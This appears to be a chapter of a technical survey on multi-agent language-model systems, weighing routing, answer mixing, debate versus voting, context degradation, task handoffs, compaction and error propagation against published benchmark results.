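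Routing helps more when the models are specialists. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for three small models, one general, one for code and one for maths, on a test of each kind. The best model averaged 54.7% across the three tests. Sending each test to the model that did best on it would have averaged 61.7%. It is also much easier to tell a maths problem from a piece of code than to predict which of several strong general models will get a particular question wrong. The routing regret that Liao and colleagues describe is therefore likely to be small when the tasks are of clearly different kinds and large when they are all of one kind.

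### The router in GPT-5

OpenAI introduced a router to a very large number of users when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* call GPT-5 in ChatGPT a "single auto-switching system". *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) says the variants included the fast and reasoning models mentioned earlier and smaller versions of both. The router was meant to replace a menu of models that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess".

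Users complained that they had lost control over which model they got, and developers complained of worse results. OpenAI said it had fixed buggy routing, and it brought back the older GPT-4o for paying customers. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Goldman that the system might be sending parts of one query to different models and joining answers that contradicted each other, though he could not confirm this. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that OpenAI soon let people choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes.

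OpenAI also used the router for safety. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explaining in September that individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics might go to a model better suited to them. In October, OpenAI reported that it had improved the fast model enough to handle signs of acute distress as well as the reasoning model did, so it began sending those conversations to the fast model instead.

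In December, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free and cheapest paid plans to the reasoning model. OpenAI's stated reason, quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, was "to maximise choice". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that automatic switching became an option in a settings menu for paying users in March 2026. By August, paying users had a slider for how much thought a response should get, and free users were about to get a "Think" button. With GPT-6, in October, a user's subscription determined the model in ordinary chats, except that the highest reasoning setting used a stronger one.

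This history shows one large company moving much of the choice of model from a router to its users. The evidence consists of complaints and product decisions, so it doesn't show how often the router chose badly. Some of the anger was about losing a favourite model, and cost may have influenced later changes. The router chose among related models from a single developer, and its choice mostly determined how long the model would think. Even perfect routing would not have removed the errors that all those models shared.

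### Resampling one model or mixing several

Some systems combine several answers by having a model write a new one from them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, arranged open models in layers, and each model read all the answers from the previous layer. Their system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, then a leading model.

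Li, Lin and colleagues asked whether the variety of models was responsible. They compared a two-layer mixture of six models with Self-MoA, which takes six answers from the best of those models and combines them using the same final model as the mixture. Self-MoA scored 65.7% and the mixture 59.1%. On its own, the best model scored 53.1% and the weakest 25.4%, so the mixture's final model received much poorer drafts.

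Across more than 70 combinations on three other tests, results tended to be better when the drafts were better or more varied, but quality mattered more. On the maths test, an increase of one standard deviation in the drafts' average quality was associated with a gain of 4.7 points, compared with 2.8 for the same increase in variety.

Mixing models did slightly better in one of their comparisons. When questions from the three specialist tests were pooled, the best combination of the code and maths models scored 60.0%, while six answers from the code model scored 59.7%. Both scored lower than asking the right specialist once, which scored 61.7%. On MMLU, where the general model and a Llama model were almost equally accurate, six Llama answers scored 71.3% and an even mix scored 70.7%. But in another test, Li, Lin and colleagues started with 30 combined answers from the general model, and adding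 the Llama model raised accuracy by about 2 points. Adding a weaker model instead lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

Chen found the same dependence on quality with newer models. Across all 455 groups of three from the 15-model pool, a majority vote was on average 2 points less accurate than the group's best member on easier questions and 10 points less on harder ones. Two weaker models can outvote a stronger one, as in Nogueira and colleagues' tests of voting programs.

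The result changed when Chen restricted the mixture to six models of roughly similar accuracy, between 74% and 86.5%. Their errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from the best model. With three answers each, the mixture beat repeated sampling from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. The gain ranged from 1 to 5 points across 60 splits of the data, but the splits reuse the same questions, so they are not independent tests. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more alike, the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

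The disagreement is therefore mostly about which models to combine. If the company's three contract readers are about equally accurate, the company should probably use all three. If one is clearly better, taking several answers from it is safer, although this can't correct a date that it misreads every time.

### Why debate adds little to a vote

In a debate, agents revise their answers after reading one another's, and a vote usually decides the final answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that most of the improvement in performance comes from the vote.

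In their theory, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and chooses each answer with a probability proportional to its count. After each round, it adds the answers it has just seen to its counts. Suppose five agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five answers will be right, and the new counts will be 6 and 4, which is still 60%. In general, if the counts add up to $S$, the agent's belief in the right answer is $p$ and it sees $n$ answers, its expected belief afterwards is

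$$\frac{Sp+np}{S+n}=p$$

Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale, which means it can move up or down but its expected next value is its current value. A debate may convince every agent of the right answer or a wrong one, but these effects cancel on average. The result requires each agent's belief in the right answer to match, on average, that of the agents it listens to.

Debate can even make the final vote less accurate, because it makes the agents' errors more alike. In the example, the majority of the five agents is right 68.3% of the time before discussion. After one round, all five have seen the same answers, so a chance excess of right or wrong answers influences all of them. Averaged over the possible outcomes, the next majority is right 66.7% of the time, even though each agent still has a 60% chance of being right.

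Tests with five copies of small, older models mostly agree with the theory. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Model | One agent | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Debate did better than a plain vote in a few cases. On medical exam questions, the Qwen agents reached 81.6% with debate and 79.4% with a vote. But on arithmetic, the Qwen vote was right 99% of the time without discussion and 67% after five rounds in which every agent saw every answer. One agent alone averaged 81%, so this debate probably made the agents less accurate, which the theory doesn't predict.

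Choi and colleagues then changed the debate rules to favour correct answers. When they locked in any correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, average accuracy rose to 82–84%, but this requires knowing the correct answers already. In a practical version, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This raised the Qwen debates' average to about 76%, still slightly below the accuracy of voting without debate.

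The theory depends most on the assumption that agents count one another's answers without weighing the reasons behind them. Debate could raise expected accuracy if agents were better at recognising a good argument than at finding one. For example, if most contract readers take 04/03 to mean 3 April, one that points to a clause giving the deadline as "the fourth of March" gives the others a reason to correct their reading. The readers that wrongly say April have no such clause to cite.

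## When dividing a long task repays the cost of handing it over

An agent reading a contract can alert other agents to a decisive clause only if it still takes that clause into account. A single agent doing a long task may overlook the clause because it read it tens of thousands of tokens earlier. If the task is divided, an agent that starts from another agent's summary may never see the clause because the summary omitted it. Whether dividing a long task is worthwhile depends largely on which of these losses is greater.

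### How accuracy falls as the context grows

Context degradation is the rise in a model's failure rate as its context grows. Long tasks give it many opportunities to occur. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next used an average of 8 million tokens over 154 turns per problem.

Anchan and Sen survey earlier measurements. Modarressi and colleagues found that 11 of 13 models scored less than half as well with 32,000 tokens of context as with a short context, and that GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Du and colleagues found that accuracy falls with longer contexts even when the model locates the relevant passage. Hong and colleagues saw a decline across 18 models, but its size varied with the task and the model.

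The results of Anchan and Sen's own pilot depend heavily on what counts as a failure. The two researchers gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, 100 arithmetic problems, each with six operations, and sampled two answers at each of five context lengths. They filled the space before the question with unrelated prose that contained no digits. At the top of the prompt, they instructed the model to end with a line giving the answer in a fixed form.

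| Tokens of context | Wrong number | Answer line missing |
|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% |

The arithmetic stayed about equally accurate throughout. At the greatest length, 51 of the 200 responses lacked the answer line, but 47 of those still contained the right number. A person would have accepted those 47, while a program that searched for the line would have rejected all 51. Repeating the instruction beside the question might solve the problem without a second agent, though Anchan and Sen didn't try it.

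A long context can also slow an agent down. In *Decoupling Reasoning from Action*, Sompalle (2026) ran GPT-4o on 15 tasks while adding distractors. With few distractors, a single agent scored higher than a system with separate planning, execution and memory on all five measures of quality. As the number of distractors rose from 6 to 25, the single agent's running time rose from 71 to 231 seconds and the divided system's from 189 to 260. Sompalle concludes that the divided system performs better under heavy load, but the single agent was still faster at 25 distractors, and both designs completed every task.

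### A model of the trade-off

Anchan and Sen treat a task as a chain of $L$ steps that must all succeed. If a step fails with probability $\varepsilon(c)$ when the context holds $c$ tokens, its log-loss is

$$g(c)=-\log(1-\varepsilon(c))$$

A step that fails 5% of the time has a log-loss of $-\ln 0.95$, or about 0.051. If steps fail independently, a run whose log-losses total $G$ succeeds with probability $e^{-G}$, because adding log-losses is equivalent to multiplying the steps' chances of success.

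Let the instructions take up $c_0$ tokens and let each step add $k$ more. At step $t$, a single agent has $c_0+kt$ tokens in its context. Now suppose that a fresh agent takes over at every step and starts from a summary of $s$ tokens. It always has $c_0+s+k$ tokens, however far the task has gone. The difference is what Anchan and Sen call the attention tax, the extra log-loss the single agent pays for its longer context:

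$$a_t=g(c_0+kt)-g(c_0+s+k)$$

The divided system pays a handoff tax $h$ instead, the reliability lost because the summary carries less than the full record. Over the whole task, division reduces the log-loss by

$$D(L)=\sum_{t=2}^{L}a_t-(L-1)h$$

It repays its cost when this is positive.

Their example is a ledger with one transaction per step. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. The log-loss at each step is 0.002 plus 0.000005 per token of context. The handoff tax is 0.02, so each handoff ruins about 2% of runs that would otherwise have succeeded. At the second step the attention tax is only 0.0005, so a handoff adds more log-loss than it removes. From the twelfth step each handoff removes more than it adds, but these gains must first offset the net losses from the ten earlier handoffs.

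If $\lambda$ is the rise in log-loss per token, the sum simplifies to

$$D(L)=(L-1)\left(\tfrac12\lambda kL-\lambda s-h\right)$$

which is positive when

$$L>\frac{2(h+\lambda s)}{\lambda k}=\frac{2(0.02+0.0015)}{0.002}=21.5$$

Division after every step therefore wins from 22 steps on.

Handing over that often is wasteful, however. In a block of $m$ steps, the growing context adds about $\lambda km/2$ to the log-loss of each step, while the handoff, spread over the block, adds $h/m$. The total is smallest at

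$$m^*=\sqrt{\frac{2h}{\lambda k}}=\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$$

In practice, blocks of four and five do equally well. The table gives each design's chance of completing the ledger without an error.

| Steps | One agent | New agent every step | New agent every five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16% |

Dividing a task into blocks of five steps is worthwhile once the task has at least eight steps. The crossover at 22 steps comes from one wasteful way of dividing the task, and a designer who tested only that way would use a single agent for some tasks that would be better divided.

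If accuracy doesn't depend on the length of the context, the attention tax is zero at every step. Dividing the task then brings the drawbacks of handoffs with no benefit, whatever the size of the blocks. Tran and Kiela reach the same conclusion from the data-processing inequality, under the same assumption. In the pilot, the curve for arithmetic was flat but the curve for the answer line was not, so the same thousand responses support using one agent when judged on arithmetic, but could support division when judged on the answer line.

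If the attention tax per step rises and then levels off, dividing a task can still be worthwhile even when the tax on any single step never exceeds the penalty for a handoff. With longer blocks, one handoff avoids the tax on several steps. In one of Anchan and Sen's numerical examples, handing over after every step is never better than leaving the task undivided, but handing over after every two steps is better for all tasks of 28 steps or more.

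### The ledger experiment

To test the model, Anchan and Sen generated ledgers that start with a balance of 50,000. The agent has to update the balance after each transaction, and some transactions refer to earlier ones. For instance, a release returns money held three to twelve steps earlier, but identifies the hold only by its number. One system kept the whole ledger in a single conversation. The other started a new conversation after every five transactions, using a note that gave the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. Both systems used gpt-oss-20b, with at most 512 tokens of output per step.

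Anchan and Sen measured the two taxes separately. In the single conversation, the failure rate per step rose from 2.1% below 2,000 tokens to 68% above 36,000. They measured the handoff tax on another 100 ledgers. The model processed twelve transactions and then did the next five twice, once with the full history and once from a note. It failed on 5.2% of steps with the full history and 2.0% with the note. After subtracting the benefit of the shorter context, they put the handoff tax at 0.036, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data don't establish that the notes lost anything.

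These figures exclude fees charged as a percentage of the balance, because an earlier mistake in the balance usually makes later fees wrong too. Late in the divided runs, the model got 3 of 55 fees wrong when the preceding balance was right, but 283 of 340 when it was wrong.

Based on the two measurements, the model predicted that dividing the task would start to give better results at 10 transactions, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 27. Both systems then worked through 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. The middle columns show a ledger as a success if every step except the fees was right and every note carried the balance over unchanged.

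| Transactions | One agent: predicted, observed | Divided: predicted, observed | Final balance right: one agent, divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46%, 50% | 61%, 69% | 49%, 64% |
| 50 | 1%, 6% | 27%, 24% | 4%, 18% |
| 100 | 0%, 0% | 7%, 11% | 0%, 10% |

The divided system did better than the single agent at every length, and every prediction was within 9 percentage points of the actual result. At 100 transactions, both systems wrote about 10,000 tokens per ledger. The single agent read 2 million tokens because it reread its growing context at every step, while the divided system read 200,000.

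All three lengths are past the predicted crossover, so the experiment didn't test the claim that one agent wins on shorter ledgers. It also didn't compare different block sizes. Anchan and Sen settled parts of their analysis only after the runs had finished, so the close match is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance would be. The single agent never wrote a list of open holds, so some of the advantage of dividing the task may come from taking notes rather than from the shorter context. The single agent also hit the output limit in 5.1% of calls, compared with 0.13% when the task was divided. Leaving out the affected ledgers didn't change the winner, but only 12 pairs remained at the greatest length.

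The experiment tested one small language model on one task, and even the divided system got nine out of ten long ledgers wrong. The theoretical model implies that the crossover comes later for language models that handle long contexts better. A company using a leading model could therefore let one agent work for longer, but it would have to measure how much longer.

### A million steps without an error

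If each handoff has a one-in-a-million chance of a loss that spoils the run, a task with a million handoffs will fail in more than 60% of runs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) avoids such losses by using a task whose complete state fits in a few lines.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes $2^{20}-1$ moves, or 1,048,575. A new call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, chose each move. Each call returned its move and the new position of every disk. The next call received these along with the rules, so the handoff contained everything it needed.

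That left the errors within each step. Meyerson and colleagues sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other. If each answer is right with probability $p$, errors are independent, and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of $k$ votes picks the right one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, the chance of completing the puzzle without voting is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The system completed the puzzle without error.

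Dividing the task made this voting practical. If an agent wrote out 1,000 moves at a time, only 37% of its attempts would be entirely correct, and with 10,000 moves almost none would be. The voters would then rarely agree on a correct block of moves.

Meyerson and colleagues also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About a tenth of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, and without the filter the first two votes on a step were both wrong much more often than expected by chance. One step still needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers shown for that step, the model mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one. The right answer won because the model made this mistake less often than it read the peg correctly.

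The result shows that a weak model can carry out a very long procedure reliably, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The prompt supplied the whole strategy, which is to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. A few lines of ordinary code could carry out the same strategy. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important problems can be divided into such small steps. In a preliminary test on multiplying large numbers, the model had to break the problem into steps itself. With enough votes, the system got every five-digit product right and about 95% of six-digit ones.

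### Division by software and by experts

Several frameworks now try to design a team of agents automatically for each kind of task. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them with a simple baseline, a majority vote over five separate answers from one model. The tests covered science questions, advanced maths, software repair and research over a fixed collection of documents.

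The baseline usually did as well or better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. Advanced maths was the main exception. With GPT-5, the best framework raised accuracy from 33.9% to 38.2% at 11 times the baseline's cost, although another reached 37.6% at about 1.25 times the cost.

Jwalapuram and colleagues found little real division of labour in the teams they examined. In one framework, the GPT-5 agents agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases. Teams with specialist roles had 53.4% accuracy on the science questions, compared with 54.4% for teams of plain assistants. Another framework searches for good workflows, but half of the 14 it selected just repeated one prompt three times and combined the answers.

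They then built a task that ought to suit a team. Each problem gives 30 days of share prices and the trades of two to six investors, and the goal is to find who could have reached a profit target first, or last. The investors' results don't depend on one another, so agents can work on them in parallel. For comparison, they designed a team by hand. One agent turns the question into a structured list, a second extracts the relevant prices and a third does the calculations. A Python program assigns the work and compares the investors' dates at the end. The table gives accuracy and the cost of the whole test.

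| Model | Five answers and a vote | Best automated team | Team designed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.0%, $478 | 63.0%, $910 | 96.5%, $555 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1%, $15 | 32.7%, $73 | 36.1%, $5 |
| GPT-4o | 22.1%, $170 | no significant gain | 22.6%, $245 |

There is only weak evidence for Anchan and Sen's view that shorter contexts explain the jump to 96.5%. Jwalapuram and colleagues give the average length of a problem as about 4,300 tokens in one place and describe a context of more than 50,000 in another. If the lower figure is right, context degradation is unlikely to account for a 40-point difference. Unlike the baseline, the team also had a correct plan for this exact type of problem and used ordinary code for the final comparison. *PACE* (2026), an analysis of many such comparisons, attributes the result to a carefully engineered workflow and outside checks. Across 360 comparisons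 between teams and repeated sampling from one model, it finds that teams scored about 5 points lower on average and did better in only 24%.

GPT-4o gained almost nothing from dividing the task because it still made retrieval and calculation mistakes on the small pieces. Division removes the errors caused by a long context, but it can't help much when the model also fails with a short one.

### Operating a phone

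*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner test, because it takes a system that operates a phone and removes the division of work while keeping almost everything else. The system is tested on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in 20 apps, such as adding calendar events or recording expenses. Five agents share the work: one plans, one tracks the subgoals, one captures the state of the screen, one decides what to do, and one turns the decision into taps and typing. Among other aids, the system checks that it typed the intended text and makes a final check that it has met the goal.

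Favreau and colleagues tested several versions twice on 90 of the tasks.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Five agents with all the aids | 79.4% |
| One agent with the aids | 53.3% |
| One agent without the aids | 41.7% |

Removing the division lowered the score by 26.1 points (95% interval 16.7 to 35.6), while removing any single aid made no significant difference. A later version of the full system averaged 98.0% on fresh instances of all 116 tasks, but Favreau and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison with one agent, so nobody knows how much of that score depends on the division.

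The reason for the gain is less clear than its size. Favreau and colleagues classified all 105 failures of the single agent without the aids, and only 12 involved losing track of the task or acting on an outdated screen. Preventing all 12 would have raised its success rate by less than 7 percentage points. Many more failures came from misreading the screen or repeating an action that hadn't worked. Some of the five-agent system's advantage may also come from extra computation. It made several model calls for each action and took a median of 281 seconds per task, compared with 137 for the single agent without the aids.

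Only one of the five agents needed a strong model, the one that decides what to do. Success was 78.9% when every agent used the strong model and 79.4% when the other four used a small one. Giving that small model to the deciding agent cut success to 10.0%. Because performance depended mostly on this agent, a systematic error in its decisions could affect every kind of task.

The five-agent system's advantage disappeared on short tasks. On simple exercises with buttons and forms, one agent with the aids succeeded 78.2% of the time and the five-agent system 70.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The five-agent system cost $0.63 per task and the single agent $0.38. This fits the crossover model, since the context has little time to grow and reduce performance during a short task.

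### One agent that clears its own context

An agent can also shorten its context without using other agents. In compaction, it replaces the record so far with a summary and continues from there. *Slipstream* (2026) calls this the dominant approach in recent frameworks for long tasks, and notes that systems often compact long before the context is full.

In Anchan and Sen's model, compacting a context and dividing a task are the same operation. Either way, the next step starts from a summary, so it incurs the handoff tax and avoids the attention tax. The winning system in their experiment could also be described as a single agent that writes a note after every fifth transaction and discards the rest of its context. *RECAP* (2026), which trains agents to compact their contexts, calls the result a "handoff summary".

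A single agent that clears its context should therefore gain as much from the shorter context as a team of copies does, and lose as much in the summary. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured that loss in *CompAct-Bench*, using 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run partway, had one of twelve models compress the record to a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue with no more actions than the original run had needed. The agent then succeeded only 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5.

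If the agent would otherwise always have succeeded, a 56.7% success rate corresponds to a log-loss of 0.57, about sixteen times the handoff tax in the ledger experiment. This overstates the usual loss from a handoff, because some of the tasks would have failed on a fourth attempt anyway and the limit on actions left the agent no time to recover lost information. The contexts were also short, averaging about 9,000 tokens for the coding tasks and 35,000 for web searches, so summarizing them lost information without preventing much degradation.

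The loss depended on where the earlier work was stored. In web searches, where the evidence existed only in the context, moving compaction from a quarter to three quarters of the way through lowered success from 52.9% to 34.6%. In coding tasks, the same change raised success from 64.0% to 86.1%, because the finished work was already in the program's files. An agent that took over those files at the later point without a summary still succeeded 71.9% of the time. For the company's assistant, this suggests saving each confirmed date and payment in a file before clearing the context.

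When a summary left things out, the agent repeated work until it ran out of actions. Summaries that presented a tentative finding as settled tended to make it stop too early with a wrong answer. For example, if a document gives a notice deadline as 04/03, which could also mean 4 March, and the summary says only 3 April, the next agent has no reason to doubt the date, whether it is a different agent or the same one with a cleared context.

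The timing of compaction matters too. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, an agent that waits until its context is full has already worked for many steps with stale or mistaken text, while one that compacts at fixed intervals may interrupt a subtask. Training can improve the summaries, and *CompactionRL* (2026) reports consistent gains on long coding tasks from training an agent together with its compaction. But *RECAP* explains that such training is difficult because the agent learns only whether the whole task succeeded, which gives little indication of which of several summaries was at fault.

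When the main agent delegates a subtask to a subagent, it keeps its own context and receives only the result. Unlike with compaction, the details of the subtask never fill up the main agent's context. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) compared this with having the main agent read the same instructions and do the subtask itself. On 64 long tasks, subagents did better than the single agent when the instructions stated exactly what information the subtask needed and what it should return. Ordinary instructions written by people rarely did so, and with these the single agent did as well or better with every model.

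Subagents also coped better as irrelevant tools filled the context, but they used considerably more tokens in total because the main agent had to repeat information to them. The clearer instructions came from earlier successful runs on the same tasks, so a company writing instructions for new work may gain less.

When a task depends on details from much earlier, being able to look up the original record helps more than either a fresh context or a better summary. *Harness as a Language* (2026) describes a simulated academic year of 1,284 tasks, many of which depend on something the student learned long before. A summary is likely to drop such details, and the dependence on earlier events makes the year hard to divide into separate jobs. On one late task examined closely in the paper, an agent with subagents failed in all 12 runs. Letta/MemGPT, which moves older text into a store that the agent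 can search, succeeded in 4 of 12 runs, and the paper's own framework succeeded in 5 of 6.

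## Whether errors spread or are caught as agents are added

Looking up the original record helps an agent recover a fact that a summary dropped. It helps less against a mistake that another agent has stated as fact, because nothing prompts the agent to check. Each agent added to a team can introduce mistakes but can also catch them. In a large controlled study, Kim and colleagues found that the balance between these effects depends heavily on the task.

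### Five designs on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of agent team on six benchmarks, giving every design the same tools and task instructions. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which are now old. One model was missing from two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark.

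| Design | How the agents work | Average success | Average turns | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Three agents work alone and the system joins their outputs | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator directs three agents and checks their work | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | Three agents debate for three rounds | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
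| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs agents that also message one another | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

On average, the three designs with some form of checking succeeded about as often as a single agent and took several times as many turns. Results differed very widely between tasks. The next table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change with two of the team designs, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

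| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent, financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Workbench, office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft, planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

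Financial analysis divides well among agents. In one example, one agent studied news and regulation, another read company filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and an orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to work through the same sources in turn and covered them less thoroughly.

Planning in Minecraft is hard to split among agents because each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks of diorite in the crafting grid and made the wall in three turns. The centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two agents mainly produced messages, which used up effort the team needed for the task. An orchestrator could have avoided this by giving the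 whole job to one agent, so the result is evidence against splitting a short chain of dependent steps, not against having more agents available.

Kim and colleagues say that they matched the total number of iterations, but the limits they list don't look equal. The single agent could take at most ten iterations, while the centralised team's three workers could take three each per round, for up to five rounds, or 45 in all. The teams did worse in planning despite the extra iterations, which makes that result more convincing. Their gains in finance are less convincing, because a single agent with as many iterations might have read more filings. The software and command-line benchmarks also used only 20 tasks each, so the score for one model in one design is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

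### What the error-amplification figures measure

The study's most quoted figures are that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. In a January 2026 Google Research post, Kim and colleagues described these as the rates at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The latest version of the paper distinguishes two measures, and neither fits that description well.

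The task-level measure compares how often the two systems fail. If $P$ is a system's success rate, it is

$$A_{\text{task}}=\frac{1-P_{\text{team}}}{1-P_{\text{single}}}$$

Kim and colleagues put the ratio of a team's failure rate to the single agent's at about 1.1 to 1.3. With the average success rates above, the independent team fails 63.0% of the time and the single agent 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. For the centralised team the ratio is 1.01. No team could have failed 17 times as often as the single agent, because even a team that always failed would fail only 1.87 times as often.

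Kim and colleagues estimated the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 by analysing the tokens in logs of the agents' runs. The figures are meant to capture the extra work that results from failures of coordination. The figure of 17.2 is therefore hard to interpret, because the independent agents exchange no messages and the paper's own classification of errors records no coordination failures for them. The study also uses one value per design for all six benchmarks, and the measure had no significant effect on success after accounting for the teams' other properties.

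The independent design joined the three outputs without comparing them or taking a majority, so its poor results also show little about voting. They show the risk of collecting several answers with no way of choosing between them, which is easy to avoid.

### Kinds of failure

Classifying the errors gives better evidence that checking works. Kim and colleagues based their classification on a taxonomy from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Mert Cemri and colleagues, 2025), which sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups. In the company's assistant, a specification failure might be an instruction that omits the date format. A misalignment between agents might be the agent handling travel mistaking the notice deadline for the meeting date. A verification failure might be a checker confirming that a date is in a valid format without comparing it with the contract.

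Kim and colleagues counted four types of error. The single agent's rates are ranges.

| Error | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaving out earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
| Failed coordination | none | none | 1.8% | 3.2% |

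Agents that worked independently of one another made about as many errors as a single agent, while an orchestrator or a debate removed many of the errors. The hybrid design, which exchanged the most messages, had a coordination failure rate of 12.4% and more numerical error than the single agent. The designs with checks reduced factual errors by an average of 22.7%. Since their average success rate hardly changed, other losses must have offset most of the benefit of the checks.

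### Whether extra agents stop helping at 45%

Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) made the general idea the title of the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The figure comes from an equation that predicts success from properties of the model, the task and the team. Two of its terms give the threshold:

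$$(0.040-0.236\,P)\,n$$

Here $n$ is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, and $P$ is the single agent's success rate. Both are measured in standard deviations from their averages. More agents help while the bracket is positive, which requires $P$ to be below $0.040/0.236\approx0.17$. This is a single-agent success rate of about 45%.

Neither number in the bracket is well established. The 95% interval for the first runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The second number looks significant if all 260 results are treated as independent (p = 0.004), but not after allowing for the similarity of results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105).

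The paper nevertheless describes the effect as confirmed after that correction, again with a p-value of 0.004. That value belongs to a different term, which shows that all designs tend to do better on tasks that are easier for a single agent. That term does not measure whether extra agents become less useful.

The benchmarks don't divide neatly at 45% either. The single agent succeeded on 62.9% of the office tasks, yet the decentralised team improved on this by 5.6%. On the command-line tasks, the single agent succeeded on only 34.4%, yet the centralised team did much worse. Kim and colleagues point out that the rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. But with 20 tasks per score, chance can produce some of this fit. A single agent whose true success rate is 45% will often score 11 points higher or lower. When its score is too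 high by chance, it passes the threshold and also looks better than the team.

The weaker claim that teams help less when a single agent already does well is plausible. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks alone leaves a team little to improve. In a later test on web research, using the best team raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34% to 48%. Choosing the best of four teams after seeing the results favours the teams, but the gain was smallest for the model that did best alone.

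*PACE* helps explain why no single percentage should apply everywhere. Like extra reasoning by one model, a round of messages corrects a share $h$ of wrong answers and spoils a share $k$ of right ones. The two effects balance when the agents' accuracy is

$$p^*=\frac{h}{h+k}$$

If messages correct 20% of wrong answers and spoil 10% of right ones, communication helps until accuracy reaches 67%. If they correct 10% and spoil 20%, it stops helping at 33%. The threshold depends on how well a particular team communicates on a particular task, so a company would have to measure it for its own assistant.

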